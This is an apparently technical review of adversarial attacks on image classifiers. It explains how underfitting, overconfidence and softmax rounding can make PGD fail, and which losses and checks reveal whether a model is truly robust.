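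They prove a stronger result for a change whose direction is chosen without looking at the network. If the network's convolutional layers don't reduce the resolution, the same image again has a 90% probability of keeping its label for a distance of at least 1.7 in that direction. This is several times the distance at which a gradient-based attack usually succeeds. Testing an untrained network with random noise could therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

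### What happens to the distance during training

De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained networks of the same design to see whether training brings the boundary closer. They trained the networks to separate odd from even digits on MNIST and to separate two arbitrary groups of five classes each on CIFAR-10. The trained networks all reached more than 98% accuracy on their training images.

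On CIFAR-10, training reduced the typical distance to the boundary by a factor of about three. On MNIST, training made little difference to the distance for real digits but reduced it for images made of random pixels. The distance was measured to any change of label, whether or not the original label was right, so the low accuracy of the random networks doesn't distort the comparison.

The untrained CIFAR-10 networks were therefore harder to fool than the trained ones, even though theory suggests that both are easy to fool at the usual budgets. De Palma and colleagues suggest that MNIST digits are easier for a network to place far from the boundary because they have a plain background and uniform size. The trained CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with accuracy 16.3 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. They may therefore have relied on noise-like patterns that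 an attacker can easily change.

Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, tracked the stages in between. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) without adversarial training. They attacked it with PGD on the full test set every four epochs, and about five times as often during the first four epochs. They measured the conditional success rate so that the network's low accuracy early in training wouldn't distort the results. The L∞ budgets were 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and each attack took seven steps, each a quarter of the budget.

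The conditional success rate showed "a slight upward trend" as clean accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, then fluctuated around a constant level. The underfit network was therefore only a little harder to fool than the fully trained one. Attacks that rotated and shifted the image showed no such trend at any stage.

Wang and Horne see the rise under PGD as evidence that the network begins to use "non-robust features" then. These are patterns that help predict the class but that a small change to the image can alter. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they conclude that networks use both robust and non-robust features from the beginning of training.

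A simpler explanation is that as accuracy rises, the network starts to get harder images right. These are likely to be closer to the boundary, so the attack's success rate could rise even if the easy images became no easier to attack. The experiment followed only one network design, so others may behave differently.

### Two ImageNet models with similar accuracy

A fully trained classifier can also have low accuracy because of its design. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models that had no special defences, with clean accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. They took 1,000 test images, excluded those that each model misclassified, and searched for the smallest change to each remaining image that would make the model give a randomly chosen wrong label. They concluded that more accurate models are easier to fool.

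For their PGD-like attack, they fitted this formula:

L∞ distance = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(1 − clean accuracy)

It gives about 0.038 (roughly 10 brightness steps) for AlexNet, a 2012 model with 56.9% accuracy, and about 0.011 (roughly 3 steps) for NASNet, which has 82.7%. Su and colleagues suggest that accurate models may be more sensitive to fine detail. For example, a model that can tell similar dog breeds apart must respond to small differences between images, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

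However, they fitted the formula to only six of the 18 models, the ones on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both more accurate and harder to fool. Among these six, higher accuracy has to come with lower robustness, because a model that was worse than another on both counts would not be on the frontier. The formula therefore describes the best combinations of accuracy and robustness available at the time, and doesn't predict how robust an arbitrary model of a given accuracy will be.

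MobileNet-0.50, a small model designed for phones, is far from the frontier. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet is 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but it was among the easiest of the 18 models to fool, while AlexNet was the hardest. We can therefore infer very little about how easy a model is to fool from a clean accuracy just under 60%.

Su and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated the comparison on the 327 images that all 18 models labelled correctly, so differences in which images each model classified correctly don't seem to explain these results. They concluded that architecture mattered more than model size, since models from the same family had similar robustness.

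### When robust accuracy rises with clean accuracy

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used an automated search to generate network designs for CIFAR-10 and measured clean and robust accuracy for 9,360 of them. Networks with higher clean accuracy generally had higher robust accuracy too, and the correlation was strong.

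The two studies used different scores. Su and colleagues measured the change needed to fool a model on images it got right, while Cubuk and colleagues measured robust accuracy, which also depends on clean accuracy. It can rise even as those answers become easier to change, as in this invented example:

| | Less accurate network | More accurate network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 50% | 90% |
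| Conditional success rate | 40% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 45% |

Cubuk and colleagues also trained their networks differently, for only ten epochs each and on batches in which half of the images were adversarial. Without adversarial training, even a very accurate CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of about zero against PGD with the usual budget of 8/255, so robust accuracy would vary too little between networks to correlate much with clean accuracy.

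Cubuk and colleagues also used a different attack, scoring the 9,360 networks with FGSM instead of PGD. They enlarged the best design from a second search, trained it for longer and compared it with the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The conditional success rates in this table are calculated from the accuracies they report at a budget of 8/255.

| | Cubuk's network | Mądry's network |
| --- | --- | --- |
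| Clean accuracy | 93.2% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 63.6% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Conditional success rate, FGSM | 31.8% | 35.7% |
| Conditional success rate, PGD | 46.2% | 42.7% |

FGSM changed a smaller share of correct answers in the more accurate network than in the less accurate one, but PGD changed a larger share. A robustness ranking based on FGSM may therefore not hold under PGD.

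Larger networks may also appear more robust partly because their clean accuracy is higher. Mądry and colleagues reported that larger networks were more robust to one-step attacks even with ordinary training. Cubuk and colleagues suggest this was because the larger networks were also more accurate. In their own search, robust accuracy was only weakly related to the number of weights.

High clean accuracy didn't guarantee high robust accuracy, though. Among the networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, robust accuracy spanned 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Clean accuracy in this group could vary by at most 15 points, so the networks must have differed in how easily the attack changed their correct answers.

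### Small margins and small gradients

Cubuk and colleagues also tested a version of the distance formula. For every MNIST test image, they divided the gap between the top two logits by the rate at which the attack closes it to predict the budget needed to change the label. They then compared this prediction with the budget that actually changed it. The two agreed closely for images near the boundary and less well for those further away, where the gradient can change more along the way.

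The table applies the formula to five hypothetical classifiers. The figures for the untrained one come from the random weighted sum, and the other numbers are invented. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Classifier | Margin | Sum of the gradient's absolute values | Estimated L∞ distance | Label changes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed | 0.07 | 0 | unlimited | no |
| Untrained | 0.34 | 44 | 0.008 | yes |
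| Underfit, with small gradients | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | no |
| Underfit, with small margins | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | yes |
| Well trained, no defence | 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 | yes |

The first underfit classifier has a margin only a tenth of the well-trained classifier's, but the classifier resists the attack because its logits respond very weakly to changes in the pixels. The second underfit classifier is as easy to fool as the well-trained one.

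The conditional success rate depends on how these distances vary across the images that the classifier gets right. Suppose the margins of an underfit network are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an attack can reduce each of them by 0.5. The attack then changes a quarter of the correct answers. If further training makes both the margins and the gradients five times as large, the margins range from 0 to 10 and the attack reduces them by 2.5, so it still changes a quarter. If the margins become five times as large but the gradients become ten times as large, the attack reduces the margins by 5 and changes half of the answers.

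Further training therefore makes a network easier to fool only if the gradients grow faster than the margins. Wang and Horne's results would fit this explanation if the gradients grew slightly faster than the margins at first and then at the same rate, but we can't confirm this from success rates alone.

Even networks that have learned nothing useful have many images close to the boundary. Cubuk and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of MNIST images, so that there was no real pattern to learn, and trained a network until it had memorised every label. When they attacked it on those same images with small budgets, the share of answers that changed grew roughly in proportion to the budget, at almost the same rate as in ordinary networks. The gaps between the top two logits followed a similar pattern in every trained network they examined, and even in sets of random numbers, with a substantial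 share close to zero.

Some attacks count as successful only if the wrong class leads by a minimum margin, which can make a weak classifier look more robust than it is. Su and colleagues ran one attack that required the wrong class's logit to be at least 40 higher than any other, although any lead would have changed the label. The attack almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50, even though that model was among the easiest to fool by every measure of distance. They explain that the range of logits differs between models, so a lead of 40 is much harder to reach in some than in others.

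## When do the gradients mislead PGD?

PGD can miss adversarial images within its budget when the gradients it follows are exactly zero or lead elsewhere. Researchers call this gradient masking. Some defences cause it by design, for example by randomly changing the image before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves the term "obfuscated gradients" for these cases. Undefended networks can have the same problem, but the best-documented cause in those networks is overconfidence, not too little training.

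### From the loss back to the pixels

Backpropagation first computes how the loss changes with each logit. For the cross-entropy loss, this derivative is the class's predicted probability minus its entry in the one-hot label, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The invented classifier from the first section gives the cat picture logits of 5.1, 3.2 and −1.7. Its probabilities are 0.869, 0.130 and 0.001, so the derivatives are −0.131, 0.130 and 0.001.

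Backpropagation then multiplies each derivative by the rate at which that logit changes with each pixel value, and adds up the results. If z is a logit, p a probability, y the true class and ∇ the gradient with respect to the pixels, then:

input gradient = (p_y − 1) × ∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ × ∇zᵢ over the wrong classes i

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as:

input gradient = the sum of pᵢ × ∇(zᵢ − z_y) over the wrong classes i

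The gradient therefore pushes the picture towards every wrong class, with each class weighted by its probability. These weights add up to 0.8 if an unsure classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.2, but to only 0.001 if a confident one gives it 0.999.

An underfit classifier is usually unsure, so the gradient of its loss with respect to the logits is large. The logits may change little when the pixels change, which makes the input gradient small, but the size of that gradient doesn't affect the sign step or the rescaled L2 step. PGD stops moving only if the derivatives are exactly zero, and steps in the wrong direction only if too many of them have the wrong sign.

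### Dead units

A ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, and its derivative there is also zero. According to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024), a unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for all inputs, and high learning rates and large negative biases (constants added to a unit's input) make this more likely. A few dead units barely hinder an attack, because the gradient can reach the pixels through the others. But *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) points out that if every unit in a layer is off, the layer outputs zero and blocks the gradient.

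The effect on PGD depends on whether the layer is off for every input or only for the current picture. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) defines the two cases separately. If the layer is off for every input and no connection bypasses it, the network is a collapsed classifier, and its zero gradient is correct.

If the layer is off only near the current picture, the zero gradient can hide adversarial images. Suppose an invented classifier has one pixel value, x, and one ReLU:

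margin = 0.05 − 4 × max(0, x − 0.55)

The original image has x = 0.50, so the unit is off, the margin is 0.05 and the gradient is zero. With a budget of 0.10, any x above 0.5625 would fool the classifier, but PGD never moves if it starts at the original image. A random start lands above 0.55 in 25% of cases, and from there the gradient leads to an adversarial image. With five random starts, at least one run would succeed about 76% of the time.

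Changing the loss can't help the runs that start below 0.55, because every loss depends on the pixel only through the logits, and the logits don't change with the pixel in that range.

### How rounding erases a confident classifier's gradient

Rounding can make a confident classifier's loss gradient exactly zero even though its logits respond strongly to the pixels. Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so a sum that exceeds 1 by less than half that gap, about 0.00000006, rounds to 1.

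Consider a classifier with two classes whose true class leads by a gap of Δ. Programs normally subtract the highest logit from all the others before applying softmax, so the two exponentials are 1 and e^(−Δ). The probability of the true class is then:

p_y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ))

At a gap of 10, e^(−Δ) is about 0.000045, and the computed sum still differs from 1. The sum rounds to 1 once the gap reaches 24 × log 2, or about 16.6. At a gap of 17, e^(−Δ) is about 0.00000004, so the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the true-class term of the gradient, p_y − 1, is exactly 0.

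The wrong class's term stays nonzero at much larger values of Δ. It is e^(−Δ), not added to 1, so rounding doesn't erase it, and single precision can represent numbers far smaller than 0.00000004. The table applies the same calculation to three number formats.

| Format | Gap at which the true-class term becomes zero | Gap at which the wrong-class term becomes zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half precision | 7.6 | 17 |
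| Single precision | 16.6 | 104 |
| Double precision | 36.7 | 745 |

(Some hardware treats the very smallest numbers as zero, which lowers the last threshold to about 87 in single precision.)

Between the two thresholds, only part of the gradient rounds to zero. Suppose raising a pixel's value slightly raises the wrong class's logit by 1 and the true class's by 2. The attacker should lower that value. But if the true-class term has rounded to zero, the computed gradient includes only the wrong class's rise, and PGD raises the value instead.

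Rounding causes this problem only for images that the classifier labels correctly, which are the ones that matter to the attacker. When the classifier is confidently wrong, p_y is close to 0 and the true-class term is close to −1.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, relied on this effect. It divides a network's logits by a constant during training but not during use, which leaves the logits very large when the network is used. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the logits again and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of handwritten digit images.

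### Failures in ordinarily trained networks

Even an undefended network can have large logits. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every gap between logits without changing any predicted label, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't discourage this for images the network already classifies correctly. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) studied the consequences in networks trained without defences or regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights), and identified three reasons why attacks missed adversarial images.

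One cause of misleading gradients was near-zero loss, which makes the gradient vanish. Many of the images that survived an attack had a loss below 0.00000001, which for two classes corresponds to a gap of more than 18 between the logits. To correct for this, the attack was changed to target the second most likely class. That class has a probability close to 0, so the loss for it is large and its gradient doesn't vanish.

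Gradients can also mislead PGD when a step turns some ReLUs on or off, because the gradient computed before the step no longer describes the network at the new picture. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, causes a similar problem when the step changes which value is largest. In one CIFAR-10 network, a single FGSM step with a budget of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. The correction replaces the ReLUs and max pooling with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, but tests the altered picture on the real network.

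The table gives accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255. "Simple" is a small convolutional network, and "Simple-BN" adds batch normalisation to it, which rescales the values inside the network. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | Corrected for near-zero loss | Corrected for switching | Both |
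| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Simple | 84.75% | 2.55% | 1.68% | 2.54% | 1.67% |
| CIFAR-10, Simple-BN | 87.09% | 6.26% | 0.10% | 6.11% | 0.07% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28 | 95.42% | 4.06% | 3.73% | 3.79% | 3.69% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-11 | 50.32% | 7.94% | 4.10% | 7.98% | 4.22% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet-50 | 57.24% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 1.58% | 0.36% |

Near-zero loss accounts for almost all of Simple-BN's apparent robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan gave ordinary PGD as many random starts as the corrected attack had in total, so extra attempts don't explain why the corrected attack did better. Switching made little difference to PGD, which takes short steps, but it mattered more for FGSM, which takes one long step. On the SVHN network, correcting for switching lowered accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69%.

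The remaining reason was that PGD took too few steps. One CIFAR-10 network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, that grew stronger during training. Under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 and five steps, this network kept 7.11% accuracy, while one trained without the penalty kept 0.12%. After 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so its gradients did lead to adversarial images, but more slowly. Starting each run in a direction in which the gradient changes quickly also helped the attack, lowering the network's accuracy from 7.11% to as little as 3.60% with the same number of gradient computations.

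Moderate weight decay helps by limiting how much the logits grow. For the Simple network, correcting for near-zero loss lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.87 percentage points without weight decay and by 0.19 points with it.

Uncorrected attacks can lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about network design. Lee and Chandrakasan compared two CIFAR-10 networks under PGD, one 16 times as wide as the other, and found the wider one 10.14 percentage points more accurate. After the corrections, the difference was 0.41 points. Pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, seemed to reduce another network's robust accuracy by more than 25 points. The true loss was below one point, but it looked larger because the original network was more overconfident than the pruned one.

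The same corrections help explain a result for a much weaker classifier. Tjeng and colleagues showed that PGD missed at most about one percentage point of the errors in a CIFAR-10 network with 27.07% clean accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan ran their corrected attack on what appears to be the same network and lowered its accuracy under attack from 23.49% to 22.86%, within half a point of the proven lower bound of 22.40%. They attribute most of the gap they closed on CIFAR-10 to near-zero loss. So a network that misclassifies about three quarters of its test images can still be too confident about some of the images it classifies correctly.

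### Zero gradients on ballot papers

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a more extreme case in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. They trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The images are only 40 by 50 pixels, and nearly all the trained classifiers were over 99% accurate on clear examples.

In an attack on a ResNet-20 trained only on clear examples, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images. A small convolutional network had zero gradients for all 500 filled bubbles but for none of the 500 empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

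They traced the zeros to the softmax layer by working through two similar images by hand. For one, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of about 98, so the wrong class's probability underflowed to zero and the whole gradient became zero. For the other, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, and the wrong class kept a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. By the calculation above, this gap of 37 is wide enough for the true-class term to round to zero in single precision. But the logits nearly mirror each other, so raising the wrong class's logit probably lowers the true class's, and the remaining gradient term should still point in roughly the right direction.

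Mahmood and colleagues repaired the attack by replacing the cross-entropy loss with the negative of the margin. The table compares the two losses using Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on two ResNet-20 networks. The comparison used only test images that the network had labelled correctly.

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
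| Clear examples only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear examples only | negative margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous | negative margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so any classifier that uses both labels has 0% accuracy against the strongest possible attack. The 100% and 64.4% accuracies in the last column must therefore be due to PGD failing to find adversarial images that exist.

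However, a zero gradient doesn't prove that the attack has missed an adversarial example at a smaller budget. The network trained on clear examples had zero gradients everywhere, yet the repaired attack also failed on every image at 8/255, so the network may really be robust at that budget. The other network had far fewer zero gradients at the first step, but its apparent robustness at the same budget was entirely false.

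Lee and Chandrakasan reported gradient masking in classifiers without a defence five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believe they were the first to see it. The ballot networks are still a useful warning because their task is so easy. A network that can separate two classes almost perfectly can keep becoming more confident for as long as training lasts.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

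In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024), the gradients misled PGD even though they weren't zero. The researchers put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. This front end adds its output to the original picture, so it can leave the picture almost unchanged. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the front end against PGD for at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of around one millionth.

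The table shows results for ResNet-18 classifiers with this front end. Standard PGD used 50 steps and five restarts, which was enough to reduce the accuracy of the same classifiers without the front end to about 0%.

| Data set | Clean accuracy | Standard PGD | Adapted PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 88% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68% | 65% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 70% | 68% | 0% |

The adapted attack computes the gradient without the front end but tests each altered image on the complete model. This works because the front end barely changes the image, so the classifier's own gradient is a good guide. The samples were small, with 500 images for each CIFAR data set and 200 for ImageNet, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

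It may seem strange that a front end can leave a picture almost unchanged and still ruin the gradient. A front end with a tiny, rapid ripple shows how this could happen. Suppose it turns each pixel value x into:

x + 0.001 × sin(5,000x)

The output is always within 0.001 of the input, or about a quarter of a brightness step. But the slope is 1 + 5 × cos(5,000x), which swings between −4 and 6 and is negative at about 44% of positions. PGD would move many pixel values the wrong way, and each new step would land at an unrelated point on the ripple.

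This front end is invented, and the real one may work differently. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found none, so rounding is an unlikely explanation. They also ran PGD with slopes estimated from the loss at pairs of nearby pictures, which would smooth out a fine ripple. On CIFAR-10, that attack reduced accuracy to 5%.

Some defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it also have a loss that changes erratically from one picture to the next. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes the loss around such a model as spiky and irregular, and reports a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.05 for the classifier alone. The standard deviation by itself would be weak evidence, since a smooth but steep loss would also vary a lot.

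### Losses that keep their gradient

If overconfidence causes the failure, the attacker can change the loss. The margin loss, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), leaves out softmax altogether:

margin loss = highest wrong logit − true logit

This loss is the negative of the margin. Its gradient depends only on the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class, and it doesn't shrink as the classifier becomes more confident.

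The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, divides the margin loss by the spread of the top logits:

DLR loss = (highest wrong logit − true logit) ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the cat picture with logits of 5.1, 3.2 and −1.7, the margin loss is −1.9 and the DLR loss is −1.9 ÷ 6.8, or −0.28. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would change the margin loss to −190 but leave the DLR loss at −0.28, and the cross-entropy gradient would be zero in single precision. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator for the ballots.

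The attacker can also keep the cross-entropy loss and divide the logits by a constant. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the rescaling alone was enough to give a much lower robust accuracy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, report results for the same model, which has 81.30% clean accuracy:

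| Loss | Accuracy after 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| Margin | 40.07% |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits | 40.12% |

Yu and colleagues rescale the logits by a different constant for each picture and each step. An earlier version divided the logits by the gap between the top two, which sets that gap to 1. They instead derive the gap that maximizes the relevant part of the gradient relative to the rounding error, which is about 1.28 for two classes. The refinement hardly matters in practice, since the earlier version had already lowered this model's accuracy to 40.15%.

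The margin and DLR losses sometimes do worse than cross-entropy. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 46.05% with the cross-entropy loss, 47.02% with the margin loss and 47.55% with the DLR loss. Rescaled cross-entropy gave the strongest attack, lowering accuracy to 45.08%.

Yu and colleagues take the consistent gains from rescaling as evidence that rounding errors are a core weakness of the cross-entropy loss. That is convincing for the model that fell from 79% to 40%, but less so for the many robust models where rescaling gained two or three points, because most robust CIFAR-10 models aren't confident enough for rounding to matter much. Rescaling also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. Close to the decision boundary, where the top two logits are nearly equal, it enlarges the logits and gives more of the weight to the wrong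 class with the highest logit. This may explain more of the smaller gains than rounding does.

### When the classifier is too unsure

Very low confidence can also mislead an attack. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) studied 19 CIFAR-10 models trained to be robust. In two of them, the logits were so close to zero that no class ever had a probability above 0.51.

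An invented example shows one way in which this can send PGD in the wrong direction. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.03 and the two wrong classes, B and C, have 0.02 and −0.03. The probabilities are about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, so B and C pull on the picture almost equally, although B is much closer to winning. Now suppose that raising the only pixel value brings B closer to the true class at a rate of 1 and moves C away at a rate of 2. The derivative of the loss is:

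0.34 × 1 − 0.32 × 2 = −0.30

PGD therefore lowers the pixel value. With a budget of 0.02, it ends with C still 0.02 behind the true class and B further behind. Raising the value by just over 0.01 would have put B ahead of the true class.

Schwinn and colleagues' attack, Jitter, divides the logits by their largest absolute value and then multiplies them by a constant, which they set to 10. In the example, the logits become 10, 6.7 and −10. B's probability is now 0.034 and C's is about 0.000000002, so the derivative is positive and PGD raises the pixel value. The normalisation also prevents the rounding problem, because it shrinks very large logits.

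Jitter also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the straight-line distance between the probabilities and the one-hot label, and adds random noise to the probabilities so that the attack tries a wider range of wrong classes. On Jin and Rinard's model, one of the two low-confidence models, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 52.34% accuracy. Normalising the logits lowered this to 18.29%, changing the loss lowered it to 18.13%, and adding noise lowered it to 7.54%. With more steps and restarts, accuracy fell to 1.03%.

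The next table compares the losses on four of the models, with the same attack and 100 steps each.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Jitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mustafa and colleagues (very large logits) | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Jin and Rinard (logits near zero) | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Ding and colleagues (high confidence) | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
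| Carmon and colleagues (typical confidence) | 61.73% | 60.61% | 60.88% | 60.08% |

Jitter was the strongest attack on all 19 models, although Schwinn and colleagues gave it an advantage by tuning its noise level separately for each one.

The results for Jin and Rinard's model are hard to explain fully. The margin loss barely helped, even though it considers only the wrong class with the highest logit. It should have solved the problem if the only cause were that all the wrong classes contributed equally to the gradient. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss changes too little from one step to the next when the logits are so close together. The sign step should still work in that case, so something else about this model probably matters too.

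### Poor training or overconfident training?

An underfit network is less likely than a fully trained one to have a near-zero loss, because its logits have had less time to grow. But low test accuracy doesn't rule out near-zero loss, since a network that has memorised its training images can assign very high probabilities to its answers on new images and still get many of them wrong. Lee and Chandrakasan's TinyImageNet networks labelled only 50% and 57% of the test images correctly, yet correcting for near-zero loss halved one network's accuracy under PGD and cut the other's by four fifths.

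Poor training can also make PGD fail. A learning rate that is too high can leave ReLUs stuck at zero, and excessive weight decay can make a short attack look weak. The best example of masking in an inaccurate network comes from training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the weights. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) shows that badly chosen settings for this training can mask the gradients. Its results suggest that private models are actually less robust than ordinary ones. Boytsov and colleagues add that the apparent robustness appeared only on MNIST and only where accuracy was low.

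Masking doesn't seem to be common in simple classifiers, though. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses images of clothing and handwritten characters to compare PGD with an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. PGD was stronger on two ordinary small networks and on nearly every type of kernel machine (a classifier that compares each input with its training examples). Only one type of kernel machine showed masking. The comparison can't rule out failures that affect both attacks.

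Underfit networks may be more likely to share the low-confidence failure than the other published ones, because their logits can also lie close together. But Schwinn and colleagues tested only models trained to be robust, so it is unknown how often this failure occurs in undertrained networks.

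## How can a robust model be told from a weak one?

A series of checks can usually show whether a small drop in accuracy comes from robustness, low clean accuracy or a failed attack. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and each result affects how to read the later ones. Most come from Carlini and colleagues, who warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their list and that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not.

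An invented example illustrates all of them. A classifier labels 42% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly before an attack and 39% after PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The attack took ten steps of 0.5/255, starting from the original image.

### Clean accuracy and predicted classes

Before running any attack, an evaluator should compare the model's clean accuracy with chance and with the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on the same data. Chance here means the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 but would be 80% on a set of medical scans where 80% of the patients are healthy.

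The next step is to count how often the classifier predicts each class. A collapsed classifier puts every image in one class, and a classifier that uses only three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes can't have a clean accuracy above 30%. An untrained network can produce the same counts but is easy to fool.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reaches about 95% accuracy. The invented classifier is underfit, but it hasn't collapsed to a few classes, since it predicts each class between 500 and 1,700 times.

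The ordinary model is also useful for testing the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a similar model without defences, because an attack that fails there is probably faulty. If the same PGD program lowers the ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 3%, it must be moving the pixels in a useful direction. It could still have smaller faults, because undefended networks are so easy to fool that even a flawed attack can succeed.

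Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a weak classifier in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*. They simulated a small quantum-computing model that detects false data in power-grid measurements. Its clean accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 50% for chance. Logistic regression on simple summaries of the measurements reached 79.2%, although with five times as much data. The quantum model had learned something, but probably less than the data allowed, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have undertrained it.

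### Attacking only the correct images

The next step is to attack only the images the classifier labels correctly, using their true labels. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) likewise calculates attack success only from images that were classified correctly before the attack.

Of the 4,200 images that the invented classifier got right before the attack, only 2,520 stayed correct. Of the 5,800 it got wrong, 1,380 became correct, because the program had attacked the predicted labels rather than the true ones. The conditional success rate is therefore 40%, and robust accuracy is 25.2%. If all 3,900 correct answers after the attack had also been correct before it, the conditional success rate would be 300 out of 4,200, or 7%. This fault did not show up with the ordinary network because it had so few wrong answers to correct.

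The true label must also stay correct after the attack. Friedewald and colleagues' attack adds false data to records, so a record labelled clean is no longer clean. A detector that then reports false data is right but is scored as wrong. On a mixture of clean and falsified records, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 6.5% at the largest budget. On records that already contained false data, where the label stayed valid, it fell from 65.5% to 17.5%. The same problem affects images if the budget is large enough to change what a picture shows.

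### The loss at each step

A plot of the loss at each step shows whether PGD is making progress. In a working attack, the loss usually rises quickly and then levels off. If it is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps or longer ones. If it never rises, the gradient may be zero, or the classifier's output may not depend on the image. A loss that jumps up and down suggests that the steps are too long or that the loss itself is irregular. An average over many images can hide these patterns, so it helps to plot some images separately.

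Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such signs into six automatic tests:

| Sign of failure | When the test raises a flag | Suggested repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable gradient | The whole input gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | Replace the part of the model that causes it when computing gradients |
| Unstable loss | Among 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs from the original by at least 10% on average | Average the gradient over many nearby points |
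| Silent success | An earlier picture fooled the model but the last one doesn't | Keep the best picture |
| Unfinished attack | The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or longer ones |
| Failed transfer | The picture fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Adapt the attack to the whole model |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even when it may change the picture without limit | Change the loss |

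Before the main attack, they use ten images to test for unavailable gradients and unstable losses, since either fault would make the full run pointless. They run the other tests afterwards.

Zero gradients are correct in a collapsed classifier, but in a confident one they can be a rounding error in the softmax. Counting the zero gradients again with the margin loss shows whether rounding is the cause.

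The invented attack has no zero gradients, but its loss is still climbing at step ten.

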